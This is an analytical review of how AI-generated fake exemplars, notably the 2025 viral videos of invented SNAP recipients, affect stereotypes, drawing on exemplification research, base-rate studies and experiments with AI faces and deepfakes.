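# Measuring how mass-produced synthetic exemplars shift beliefs about real social groups

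## What synthetic exemplars are and why their effect is hard to measure

An exemplar is a single case shown as an instance of a group or a problem, such as one patient in a news report about a disease. A synthetic exemplar is a case invented with generative AI. The person and the event are made up, but the group the person seems to belong to is real. Researchers in psychology and communication have studied ordinary exemplars for decades, mostly to learn how much a few vivid cases change what people believe about a whole group. Generative AI has made exemplars cheap to produce in bulk, which raises the question of how large numbers of invented people affect beliefs about real groups.

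### The food-stamp videos of 2025

One well-documented example is the AI-generated videos of supposed food stamp recipients that spread on TikTok and other platforms in the United States in October and November 2025. A federal government shutdown was threatening payments under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food and which many Americans still call food stamps. *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that most of the videos showed Black women arguing with shop staff about their benefits, stealing from grocery stores, or boasting about living on public assistance without a job. KFF found several that had gathered millions of views within days. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* describes others in which women called themselves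 "set" because of the benefits they drew for children by several fathers.

Duke (2025), in *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, traced one clip for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. The 15-second clip, which appeared on TikTok on 28 October, shows a reporter with a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone interviewing a woman on the street. She says she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. The channel that posted the clip labelled it as AI-generated, but copies on other platforms carried no label. The sum alone was a reason to doubt the clip, because a benefit above $2,500 would require a household of at least twelve. The US Department of Agriculture's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Maximum Allotments* set the limit in Georgia at $1,789 for a household of eight, plus $218 for each further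 member.

On 31 October Fox News Digital published a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown", which quoted several TikTok videos as the words of real recipients, according to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*. After online commenters pointed out that the videos were AI-generated, Fox changed the headline to "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral", rewrote the text, and added an editor's note that the article had reported on apparently AI-generated videos "without noting that". The technology blog Techdirt objected that the note understated the error, since the story existed only because Fox had believed the videos.

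Fox's correction of a story that had treated AI-generated women as real seems to have contained its own mistake. The first version quoted a woman who said it was the taxpayer's responsibility to take care of her kids. Wilkins reports in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People* that the rewritten version kept the quotation but described the video as apparently AI-generated. HuffPost, however, reported that this woman was real and that someone had cut the clip to remove the context that she was joking.

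The women in the videos look little like SNAP recipients as a whole. *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households* (Ward and Monkovic, 2026) gives the latest official figures, which cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. Non-Hispanic white people made up 35.5% of recipients, African Americans 24.7% and Hispanic people 16.5%, and the records give no race for another 16.6%. White recipients are therefore the largest group but not a majority, although HuffPost and Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* both called them a majority. African American women and girls made up 14.0% of recipients. Children made up 38.7% and people aged 60 or over 19.9%. The average household had 1.9 members and received $341 a month. Among households with children, 54% had earnings from work.

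Selling benefits is fraud, and proven fraud is rare. According to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report cited by HuffPost, investigators found that a recipient had committed fraud in about 14 of every 10,000 participating households. The true share is presumably higher, since investigators don't catch every case, but it would have to be about seventy times higher to reach one household in ten.

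### From one case to a belief about a group

The base rate is the true share of a group that has a given trait. Among SNAP recipients, the base rate of being a Black woman or girl is 14.0%. The base rate of selling benefits is small, but nobody knows it exactly. A stereotype is a belief that links a trait to a social group, whether accurate or not. The videos drew on the stereotype of the "welfare queen", a woman, usually Black, who lives well by cheating the benefits system. Researchers can often quantify a stereotype by asking people to estimate the base rate. The difference between their estimate and the true share is their error.

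The exemplification effect is the change in people's judgment of a whole class caused by seeing individual cases. Some communication researchers, including Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013) in *Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?*, use the term more narrowly to mean the stronger influence of exemplars compared with base-rate information. The broader definition suits the SNAP videos better because a person scrolling through TikTok usually sees the woman and no statistics.

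One woman on a street in Atlanta could change an estimate about 40 million people because audiences seldom treat an exemplar as a report about one individual. Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave point out in *Effects of popular exemplars in television news* that a single person's statement in the news implies that a whole group shares the experience. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann, who developed the theory of exemplification, explained the effect through memory. In *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior* (2020), he argued that dangerous incidents force attention and enter memory with hardly any thought, so people recall them more readily than abstract information, which is usually more reliable. He also expected the relative influence of emotional cases to grow over time. Experiments have often found that exemplars outweigh statistics, though Scherr and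 colleagues cite some in which statistics had more influence.

This theory draws on two mental shortcuts described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). People who use the first, the availability heuristic, judge how common or plausible something is by how easily cases of it come to mind. For example, someone might estimate the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. The shortcut usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when cases are memorable for reasons other than frequency, such as a clip of a woman screaming at a cashier, which people remember even if such scenes are rare.

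The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging probability by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate it with Steve, who is shy and tidy and has a passion for detail. People rank his likely occupations by how well he fits the stereotype of each, so they rank "librarian" first and ignore the fact that there are many more farmers than librarians. One experiment measured this neglect by having participants read personality sketches of people supposedly picked at random from 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants heard that 70 of the 100 were engineers, and others heard that 30 were. Bayes' rule says that the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Everyone read the same sketches, so the odds in the two conditions should have differed by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, but the two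 groups gave essentially the same answers.

Availability and representativeness affect how people answer different questions about SNAP. A viewer who wonders what share of recipients sell their benefits is estimating the probability of a trait given the group, and will tend to answer from the cases that come to mind. A viewer who sees a stranger at a checkout and wonders whether she is on food stamps is estimating the probability of the group given the traits, and will tend to answer from resemblance. These two probabilities can differ greatly, and people easily confuse them. In the same weeks of 2025, a chart circulated that put the share of households receiving SNAP at 45.6% for people of Afghan ancestry and 8.6% for white people. Tuquero (2025), in *Who gets food stamps?*, found people sharing it as if it showed the makeup of SNAP recipients. Afghan households are a tiny fraction of those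 on the programme because the group is small, even though a large share of it receives SNAP.

### Invented cases and selected cases

Misleading exemplars are much older than generative AI. The "welfare queen" goes back to a real person, Linda Taylor of Chicago, who cheated the government out of thousands of dollars in the 1970s. Ronald Reagan cited her misdeeds in campaign speeches. Even a true case can mislead when a speaker presents a very unusual person as typical.

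Fabrication, like selection, does not require AI. In *Video Does NOT Show Mother Of Six*, Miller (2025) examined a viral rant, from the same weeks as the AI clips, by a woman whose food and housing benefits had supposedly fallen from $4,300 a month to $19. She had previously said that she posts such rants as satire.

Synthetic video greatly reduces the effort of producing an exemplar. A journalist who wants to show a recipient who cheats has to find one, and if about one household in 700 has committed fraud (roughly the detected rate), a random search will turn up one case per 700 visits on average. Someone with a video generator only has to type a sentence, which Axios notes can even contain typos, so the number of cases they can show doesn't depend on how common fraud is. Platforms also let users earn money from the interactions their posts attract, which gives the makers of these clips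 a reason to produce what angers people most, and that is unlikely to be what is most typical.

The clips also look independent of one another because each has a new face and a new voice, whereas an actor who performs every rant herself shows the same face each time. A viewer who sees ten clips in a week seems to have heard from ten strangers, and agreement among strangers is normally good evidence. If a viewer thinks that one sincere confession doubles the odds that selling benefits is common, ten independent confessions would multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if one person typed ten variants of a single prompt, the ten clips hold no more information than one does, and that one should not change the odds because no real recipient had any part in it. People are bad at correcting for this redundancy even with honest material. Tversky and Kahneman observed that consistent inputs make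 people more confident in a prediction, although inputs are most often consistent because they are redundant, and redundancy makes the prediction less accurate.

Finally, an invented case has no real event behind it that anyone could check. A biographer could reconstruct what Linda Taylor had done. Duke looked for the Atlanta video and its reporter on Fox 5's website, found neither, and learned that a veteran of the station did not recognise the reporter. The strongest evidence that the video was synthetic was the label on the original TikTok post. Anyone checking an unlabelled copy has no name or address to look up, and failing to find the woman is weak evidence that she does not exist.

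Even a completely successful fact-check misses most of the problem, because the clip need not make any false general claim. The woman in Atlanta says that she sells her food stamps. Her "we" hints that others do the same, which is true of some recipients, but she doesn't say how many. Viewers are misled by the impression they form of how common this is. The chart of SNAP use by ancestry was easier to check because it contained percentages, which Tuquero could compare with the official ones. For the video, a fact-checker can say only that the woman is not real, and a viewer can accept that and still believe there are plenty like her. Axios found one user who had identified a video as fake but still encouraged others to share it because it fitted the user's view of SNAP fraud.

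### Why the effect is diffuse

It is harder to tell whether the videos changed anyone's beliefs than coverage at the time suggested. Journalists mostly pointed to view counts and comments. For instance, under a clip of a woman who claimed to sell her benefits, HuffPost found a commenter who wrote that this was why the government was taking SNAP away. That looks like generalisation, carrying a judgment over from individual members to their group, but the commenter may have held the same opinion long before seeing the clip. The effect of the clip is the difference between what a person believes after seeing it and what the same person would have believed without it, and nobody can observe the second.

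Comparing people who saw the clips with people who did not is a poor way to measure the clips' effect. The two groups differ in other ways, partly because platforms recommend such videos to users who have lingered on similar ones. Comparing opinion before and after October 2025 is no better, since the shutdown kept SNAP in the news for weeks, and real recipients, politicians and misleading charts appeared in the same feeds as the invented women.

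The effect is also likely to be diffuse, meaning a small change spread over many people and messages, with no single message that can be shown to have caused it. Suppose five million people each see four clips from different accounts, and their average estimate of the share of recipients who cheat rises by one percentage point. Hardly any of them would notice, since a person asked twice in a month might give answers further apart than that. Deleting any one clip would have changed almost nothing, so a moderator who judges posts one at a time would have little reason to act, even though the clips together had shifted viewers' average belief about a public programme.

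To detect a change of this kind, researchers have to randomly assign people to see synthetic exemplars, real ones or none, and ask them for a number that researchers can compare with official records, such as the share of recipients who have some trait. They also have to vary the dose (the number of distinct exemplars a person sees in a given period) and repeat the question days or weeks later. To estimate the change in a whole population, they then have to combine the shift they find with data on how many people see such clips and how often.

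## What experiments on single cases and base rates have found

In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett ran one of the oldest experiments on exemplars, and one of the closest in subject to the SNAP videos. They had people read a vivid story about one woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, others that she was atypical, and the rest nothing either way. The story made attitudes towards welfare less positive, and according to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* it did so whether readers had heard that she was typical or atypical. In a companion experiment the single case was a prison guard, humane in one version of an interview and inhumane in the other. People again drew conclusions about guards in general, even when the experimenters had described this one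 as atypical.

A reader who believed the case was an exception should have changed their view much less than one who thought it typical, since an exception carries little information about everyone else. Readers' attitudes could have changed even if they didn't come to think that more welfare recipients were like the woman in the story. Someone can accept that such women are rare and still think worse of a programme that supports even one of them.

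The experiments also have a weakness that adding participants would not fix. Everyone who read about welfare read about the same woman, so the effect may depend on some detail of her life or on how the author described it. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that using too few stimuli limits how far a result extends to other cases and can also leave researchers wrong about what they varied. For example, researchers who compare a humane guard with an inhumane one may also be varying how intelligent the guard seems.

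### Cases against statistics

In five experiments published in 1994, the German communication researchers Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt varied the number of exemplars in a report and whether they agreed with the report's base rate. A report might state that most people held one opinion and then quote mostly people who held the other. Participants' estimates of public opinion followed the people quoted more than the base rate. Their own opinions shifted too. Lefevere and colleagues note that participants moved away from the base rate when the exemplars conflicted with it.

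Scherr and colleagues estimated these effects at d = 0.49 to 1.09, depending on the topic. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.49 means that 69% of the people who saw one version gave a higher answer than the average person who saw the other, and a d of 1.09 means that 86% did.

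Scherr and colleagues found a more lopsided result in their own experiment. They showed 112 students at a German university a screenshot from a website for rating professors. In it, one student either praised or criticised a fictitious Professor W., and the same comment reported that "the other 13 students" found him always helpful or never helpful. Half the participants saw one student contradict thirteen. When participants were asked what students at his university thought of Professor W., the single opinion had an effect size of .71 and the opinion of the thirteen only .11. The measure is eta squared, here the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factor is set aside. The gap narrowed as the questions came closer to action, and for the likelihood of enrolling in his course the figures were .16 and .11.

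The .71 is close to a best case. Scherr and colleagues had tried nine versions of the material on 288 other people and chose the one in which the case affected perceived public opinion and personal opinion most differently. Participants also heard about the thirteen only through the one student, and they could reasonably trust what he said about his own experience more than what he said about the others'.

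Statistics do not always have less influence than individual cases. *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000) reports an experiment that reversed the usual procedure by keeping the exemplars constant and varying the statistics, which agreed with the exemplars, contradicted them, or were absent. The statistics had a substantial effect on judgments and an indirect one on attitudes. The relative effects of cases and statistics always depend on how much the experimenter varies each. If the cases range from glowing to damning while the statistic moves only from 45% to 55%, the cases will look more powerful partly because the experimenter varied them more.

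The classic demonstration of base-rate neglect looks weaker in a large sample. Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave almost the same answers whether a group contained 30 engineers or 70. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the same problem about a man called Jack. On average, people put the probability that Jack was an engineer at 52% when there were 30 engineers and 68% when there were 70. Those averages imply that the odds differed by a factor of about 1.9, while Bayes' rule requires 5.4. In a later wave, the averages were 52% and 71%, a factor of 2.2. So people used the base rate, but far less than they should have. This is a reason to doubt that people ignore base rates altogether. However, the problem asks people to judge an individual using information about a group, which is the reverse of generalising from a clip, so it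 doesn't measure how far a single case shifts a belief about a group.

### The failing farms

The most useful early experiment on this question was about American family farmers. Zillmann, Gibson, Sundar and Perkins describe it in *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996). They wrote several versions of a news report on farmers in trouble, who were a minority of all farmers. The selective version contained only case histories of failing farms. The representative version contained failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and a blended version mixed the two more evenly. The general information in the report was also precise in some versions and vague in others.

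Readers then estimated how many farms were failing. Those who had read the representative cases were the most accurate and those who had read the selective cases were the least, even though the report also contained general information that could have corrected their estimates. The team presented two experiments with this pattern at a conference in 1994, and in both, readers of the mixed cases fell in between. Replacing vague wording with figures made almost no difference.

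Readers in the conference version did not rate the three selections of cases as differently informative, so asking them whether a report had given them a fair picture would not have revealed the error. They did find the selective report more distressing than the representative one. Because the two reports differed in emotional force as well as in the proportion of failing farms, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the error.

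The researchers questioned some people shortly after they read the text and others one or two weeks later. The differences between versions persisted in the later answers, so the effect was more than a momentary reaction. Because the comparison was between different people, the results do not show how any one reader's estimate changed.

Of these experiments, the farm study comes closest to measuring a base-rate error, because the researchers could compare each estimate with a known share. It also shows why the exemplification effect, or how far cases move readers' estimates, is not enough to determine whether the cases mislead them. Suppose 10% of farms are failing and readers start out believing that 5% are. If a few sad stories raise the average estimate to 9%, the exemplification effect is four percentage points, but the error shrinks from five points to one. If readers start at 15% instead,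 the same four-point shift increases their error from five points to nine.

### What the meta-analyses pooled

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into averages, cover this research. Their headline figures look alike but compare different things.

Bigsby and colleagues (2019) pooled 26 effects from 5,480 people and found that messages containing exemplars were more persuasive than messages containing base rates or no exemplars, with an average effect of 0.26. This figure appears to be a d, the usual measure for a difference between two groups. If so, about 60% of the people who saw exemplars scored above the average of those who did not. If it is instead a correlation, which meta-analysts also use, the effect is about twice as large, equal to a d of 0.54. For comparison with correlations from other meta-analyses, a d of 0.26 converts to a correlation of about .13.

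Persuasion outcomes are measures such as attitudes and intentions. A health campaign succeeds if more people get vaccinated after hearing from a patient, and it may not matter whether they know how common the disease is. Unlike the answers in the farm study, an attitude towards vaccination can't be checked against an official figure. The 0.26 therefore supports the general claim that exemplars influence people, but it can't be converted into percentage points of error in beliefs about a group.

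Krämer and Peter (2020) separated kinds of judgment and found the strongest effects on what communication researchers call first-level reality judgments. These are beliefs about what the world is like, such as how common something is or what the public thinks. The finding is encouraging for measuring stereotypes with frequency questions. It also fits the results of Scherr and colleagues, whose single case affected perceived opinion much more than personal opinion.

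But the effects were less robust once Krämer and Peter allowed for dependence between measurements. Experiments on exemplars often ask the same people several questions, and a meta-analyst who enters each answer as a separate result counts those people more than once. Averaging three unrelated outcomes from one group of participants would cut the variance to a third of a single outcome's, but if the outcomes correlate at 0.7, it falls only to (1 + 2 × 0.7) ÷ 3, or 80%. The true standard error is then about one and a half times what an analyst who ignored the correlation would report. Dependence need not make the average effect smaller, but it makes the evidence for that effect weaker than one would expect from the number of published results.

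In research on prejudice, McIntyre, Paolini and Hewstone (2016) combined 107 independent tests, with 5,393 participants, of how far information about individual members of a stigmatised group changes people's judgment of the group. The average correlation was .28, equivalent to a d of about 0.58. That is fairly large by the standards of the field. *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized*, which draws on 149 meta-analyses, reports an average correlation of .21, with three-quarters of those analyses finding less than .29.

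Of the three figures, only the .28 directly concerns generalisation from a member to a social group. But most of this research aimed to reduce prejudice, and *Meta-analysis shows a Goldy Lock's effect in stereotype change* (2016), a summary by the UON School of Psychology at McIntyre's own university, describes information that does not fit the stereotype. A pleasant, competent member of a disliked group gives people a reason to revise their belief, while the woman who boasts about selling her food stamps gives many viewers a reason to keep theirs. Viewers may accept her more readily because she fits the stereotype, or their beliefs may shift less because they already held it. The .28 does not show which, and it would be a mistake to reverse its sign and use it as a forecast for the SNAP clips.

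The number of exemplars and their typicality both changed the size of the effect. Moderately atypical members produced the most generalisation, a result that models of category learning try to explain. According to the university's summary, there can be too much information as well as too little. If that holds for synthetic exemplars, the effect is unlikely to increase linearly with the number shown.

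In a second analysis, McIntyre and colleagues looked at cues that affect whether people include an exemplar when they judge its group. Cues to include the exemplar shifted judgments of the group towards it (assimilation), while cues to exclude it shifted them away (contrast). The same exemplar could therefore make a group look better or worse. These opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so a small average change in a survey would not prove that a set of clips had left everyone's beliefs unchanged.

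### Small samples and missing failures

The 107 tests behind the pooled correlation of .28 had about 50 participants each on average. In a study of 50 people, a correlation must reach roughly .28 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. So if the pooled figure is correct, a test of average size would have detected the effect only about half the time. Bigsby and colleagues' effects are based on about 211 people each. If each study split its participants evenly between two groups, it would have detected a d of 0.26 slightly less than half the time.

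Such odds would do little harm if every result were published, but journals prefer significant findings, and a small study can only get one by overestimating a modest effect or by luck. As a precaution, McIntyre and colleagues entered non-significant results as zero, which lowers the average. When a study had several measures of generalisation, they used the one its authors had focused on, and acknowledged that this might raise the average slightly. Neither choice accounts for experiments that were never written up.

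Research on the ease-of-retrieval effect, a close relative of the availability heuristic, shows that an effect supported by a meta-analysis can still fail to replicate. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a meta-analysis of many small studies that estimated the effect at a d of about 0.4, even after correcting for publication bias. Yet a test in a large, nationally representative sample failed to reproduce it, as did the first preregistered replication of the original experiment. The correction may not have removed all of the bias. Exemplification effects may well prove more reliable, since they have appeared across different topics and laboratories, and several of the individual effects are large. But a pooled average from small studies is weak evidence that they will replicate.

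Reliance on student samples is the other obvious worry, and Lefevere and colleagues did better than most. Their Belgian internet panel varied in age, sex and education, though it was not representative of the country. Each of the six conditions had at least 200 people who watched the whole clip. A professional crew filmed a fake news item about whether a town should spend money on a motorway junction or on bike paths, and the researchers placed it inside a real broadcast. Depending on the condition, viewers then heard from three local people, an expert or a politician, all speaking for one side.

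After the clip, support for bike paths ranged from 52.9% among people who had heard locals back the junction to 69.7% among people who had heard an expert back the bike paths. Lefevere and colleagues had also measured attitudes beforehand, which many earlier experimenters had not. They concluded that ordinary people influenced viewers more than experts did and, in particular, more than politicians did. But viewers saw three locals and only one expert or politician, so some of the locals' advantage may have come from their number. The researchers accepted this imbalance for the sake of realism and kept the total speaking time roughly equal. They measured viewers' own opinions about spending, so even this larger test doesn't show how common viewers came to believe something was.

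### When generalising from a case is reasonable

A shift towards the exemplars can be sensible, though much of this literature treats it as a mistake. A journalist who illustrates a story about farmers with a failing farm implies that the farm is a fair example, and most readers have no other sample to go on. Readers who trust the journalist therefore have good reason to learn from the example.

How much a reader should learn from the cases in a news report depends on how the journalist found them. A reader might believe that 10% of a group has some trait, about as firmly as if she had met ten members and one had it. A report then shows her four more members, all with the trait. If the journalist picked them at random, she should now count five out of fourteen and raise her estimate to about 36%. If the journalist went looking for people with the trait, the four cases show only that such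 people exist, which she already knew, and she should stay at 10%. The report looks the same to her either way, so she can't tell from it whether moving to 36% is good reasoning or a serious error.

A few cases should shift readers' estimates much less when the report also gives a credible statistic. If the same report cites a survey that found the trait in 100 of 1,000 members, four more cases would raise the estimate only from 10% to 10.4%, even if the journalist had chosen them at random. Large effects from a few cases are therefore hard to defend as rational when readers have good statistics, unless they distrust the statistic or fail to take it in.

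Peter and Zerback (2017), in *The role of similarity in exemplification effects*, found some evidence that readers do discriminate. They gave 146 students an article about a plan to restrict access to a public recreation area by raising entrance fees. The article quoted four citizens on the plan, three on one side and one on the other. The four were young for some readers and elderly for others. The students then estimated what percentage of young citizens, elderly citizens and all citizens supported the plan.

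The students' estimates for young citizens followed the young commenters and hardly changed with the elderly ones. For elderly citizens, they relied more on the elderly commenters. Peter and Zerback describe this behaviour as "at least in part" rational. The interaction behind this pattern was small (eta squared = .04), and the reported F value corresponds to a p-value of about .02, not below .01 as printed in the article. The result is decent evidence, but it comes from only one sample of students.

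The same students relied on either set of commenters when they estimated the opinion of all citizens, though neither four pensioners nor four people in their twenties are a good sample of a city. They seem to have checked only whether the commenters belonged to the group in question. This fits the psychologist Klaus Fiedler's argument in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* that people lack the ability to understand and correct for the way a sample reached them, so any bias in the sample carries over into the judgment. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's result is also consistent with this argument, since their readers failed to correct for the bias even though they did not have to detect it themselves.

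A viewer of the SNAP clips can apply the same test as Peter and Zerback's students and still go wrong, because the women appear to be recipients and so seem to belong to the group whose behaviour she is judging. Her reasoning may be ordinary, and her mistake is believing that somebody found these women among real recipients. This makes little difference to measurement, since an estimate that moves away from the official figure is less accurate however sensibly she reached it. But it does matter for a remedy, since a viewer who generalises because she thinks the sample is fair should change her mind on learning how the clips were made, while one who never considers the sample may not.

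### Many invented cases about a familiar group

Earlier experiments also used invented cases. Lefevere and colleagues scripted their news item and Scherr and colleagues made up Professor W., which let them hold everything else constant. So there is already evidence that an invented person can influence people who believe that person is real. But these experiments did not show viewers a large number of fabricated people who all seemed to belong to a group the viewers already had beliefs about, a combination that generative AI makes easy.

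Participants saw very few cases, such as one student's comment, three passers-by or four citizens, usually in a single sitting. The percentage estimates of Peter and Zerback's students had a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points, so a d of 0.26 on such a question would be a shift of about five points. Multiplying that by ten wouldn't reliably predict the effect of forty cases, because the effect might level off after the first few. Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues argue in *Learning Too Much From Too Little* that false stereotypes about faces arise from a few exemplars and persist because people then sample too little to correct them. If beliefs about benefit recipients form in the same way, the first few cases would do most of the damage. Repeated clips could also work mainly by keeping an old impression from fading, which a twenty-minute experiment would not detect.

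The effect of familiarity is also uncertain. Scherr and colleagues chose a fictitious professor so that no participant would already have an opinion of him. In the arithmetic above, the reader whose belief was worth ten acquaintances went from 10% to 36% after four cases that she took for a random sample. If her belief had been worth a hundred, the same cases would have brought her only to 13.5%. Results from unfamiliar topics might therefore exaggerate what happens with welfare recipients or immigrants, about whom most adults have heard a great deal. But Scherr and colleagues cite experiments by communication researcher Gregor Daschmann in which prior attitudes reduced exemplification effects only marginally, and the effects persisted even when people had repeated personal experience of the subject. Hamill's welfare story and the farm study concerned real groups, but neither tested a stream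 of separate messages from apparently unrelated people.

Participants in these experiments also had little reason to suspect that the people they saw did not exist. Lefevere and colleagues waited until after the experiment to email viewers that the news item was fabricated. The viewers' answers therefore do not reflect a source discount, which is the reduction in weight that viewers give a case because it is, or may be, fabricated. On TikTok, by contrast, one copy of a clip may carry an AI label while another does not, and commenters on both may argue about whether the person shown is real.

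## What experiments with AI-generated people have found

In newer experiments, researchers show participants AI-generated people, and some disclose this. The results give a first idea of how large the source discount is. But few of these researchers asked participants how common a trait is in a group, so the findings don't apply directly to stereotypes.

### Pictures of financial managers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, whereas men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs in the United States. The researchers then ran an experiment with 100 people. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people (a White, an Asian and a Black man, and a woman of each race) and clicked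 on the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the AI-generated headshots, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

Participants chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at fractals instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. Compared with the control group, the pictures raised the choice of White men by about seven percentage points, which is assimilation. Glickman and Sharot got the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task, but they did not test how long the shift lasts.

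This happened even though the researchers had told participants that the pictures came from Stable Diffusion. Participants may have had some reason to be influenced, since pictures from a program trained on a huge number of photographs could carry some information about who holds a job. In another of their experiments, labeling answers as an AI's increased their influence. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, saw someone else's answer, and could then change their own. When they disagreed with a human's answer, they switched 11.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's. People therefore give less weight to a source labeled as AI only if they think AI is a poor source on that question.

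The seven points are a change in the percentage of clicks, not in participants' estimates of the share of financial managers who are White men. A participant who thinks White men are slightly more likely than anyone else to be financial managers should click on the White man every time, and so should one who thinks they hold nearly all the jobs. The percentage of clicks therefore shows which way beliefs moved, but the difference between it and an official figure doesn't measure how wrong those beliefs are.

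AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found a similar shift in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. People became more biased after seeing AI faces from a narrow range of races and genders, and less biased after seeing an inclusive range. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no detectable difference. The paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

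The team also audited a version of Stable Diffusion, and the results suggest that it can produce stereotyped pictures even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. When the prompt was about poverty or crime, most of the pictures showed Black people. When it was about terrorism, Middle Eastern people appeared most often and none of the pictures showed a White person. Someone who asks for a video of a benefit recipient without mentioning race may get a similarly skewed result.

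Reducing bias does not always improve accuracy. AlDahoul and colleagues built an inclusive generator that shows six racial groups in roughly equal numbers, and men and women equally often. Those proportions are a choice about how to depict people, and few occupations or benefit programmes match them. A viewer whose estimates moved towards equal shares could therefore end up further from the official figures.

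Pictures of real people can have similar effects. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) cites *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) as evidence that online images can amplify gender bias more than text does and can shape viewers' beliefs. Alvero and colleagues then studied judgments of real individuals rather than beliefs about categories, and found a shift in the opposite direction.

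### Why real candidates looked worse

In their preregistered hiring experiment, 570 US adults assessed applicants for a customer-support job. Each participant first rated four applicants that were the same for everyone, then rated 20 more. Twelve were real people whose photographs and qualifications did not vary between groups. The other eight had unmodified photographs for one group, retouched versions of those photographs for another, and very attractive AI-generated faces for a third.

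Participants who saw the AI faces advanced the twelve real candidates to an interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% among those who saw unmodified photographs. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Participants who saw retouched photographs advanced the same candidates 78.2% of the time, so retouching did not lower the interview rate.

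This is a contrast effect, because judgments of the real candidates moved away from the faces shown. Participants rated the AI-faced applicants slightly more hireable and trustworthy than applicants with real photographs in the same positions. The attractive faces seem to have set a standard that the real candidates then failed to meet. Contrast of this kind doesn't require AI, since the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres showed in 1980 that seeing very attractive people can lower later ratings of others' attractiveness.

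The experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of beauty. Other raters had given the AI faces an average attractiveness of 5.75 out of 7 and the real faces 2.99. The retouching imitated a one-tap filter in the photo-editing app Facetune. It did not change the shape of the face, and it raised the attractiveness score assigned by a computer by only 0.127 points. The comparison therefore shows that a light filter had no effect, but real people as attractive as the AI faces might have had the same effect as the AI faces. The two sets of faces also differed in racial make-up and polish. A fourth group that saw photographs of real people rated around 5.75 would have helped to separate the two effects.

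Ordinary AI pictures probably have a smaller effect than those in the hiring experiment, where the gap in attractiveness was 2.76 points. Human raters found faces from each of 23 generators more attractive than photographs, but by only 0.34 to 2.06 points on average.

Alvero and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect grew with the number of AI faces a participant had already seen, but this is weak evidence that the number doesn't matter. Each additional face lowered later hireability ratings by an estimated 0.017 points. This was not statistically significant, but over seven more faces it would add up to 0.12 points, most of the total effect. For trustworthiness, the estimate was close to zero. With only eight faces in a single session, the experiment could not distinguish a steady build-up from an effect that was complete after the first face or two.

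A stream of clips showing invented benefit cheats could produce both assimilation and contrast in the same viewer. She might raise her estimate of how many recipients sell their benefits, and also find a real recipient she meets unusually honest by comparison. A researcher who asked only how she felt about that recipient would miss the change in her estimate, and might even conclude that the clips had helped the group.

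### The faked confession

Unlike the pictures of managers, which came from a program trained on real photographs, a faked confession gives a viewer who knows it is fake no reason to change a factual judgment. When it affects the viewer's judgment anyway, psychologists call this continued influence, the effect that information still has on people's judgment after they have been told it is false.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local government official, seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting he had taken a bribe. The researchers had used face-swapping software to put another actor's face on the man in the film. Some participants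 first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group instead watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The researchers labelled the midpoint "impossible to say", which is the right answer for someone with no evidence. In Experiment 1, the average rating was 0.87 among people who had read the warning and −0.40 in the control group. Warned participants also thought Carter less suitable for public office. Only 13% of them cited the warning as their sole reason for declining to call him guilty.

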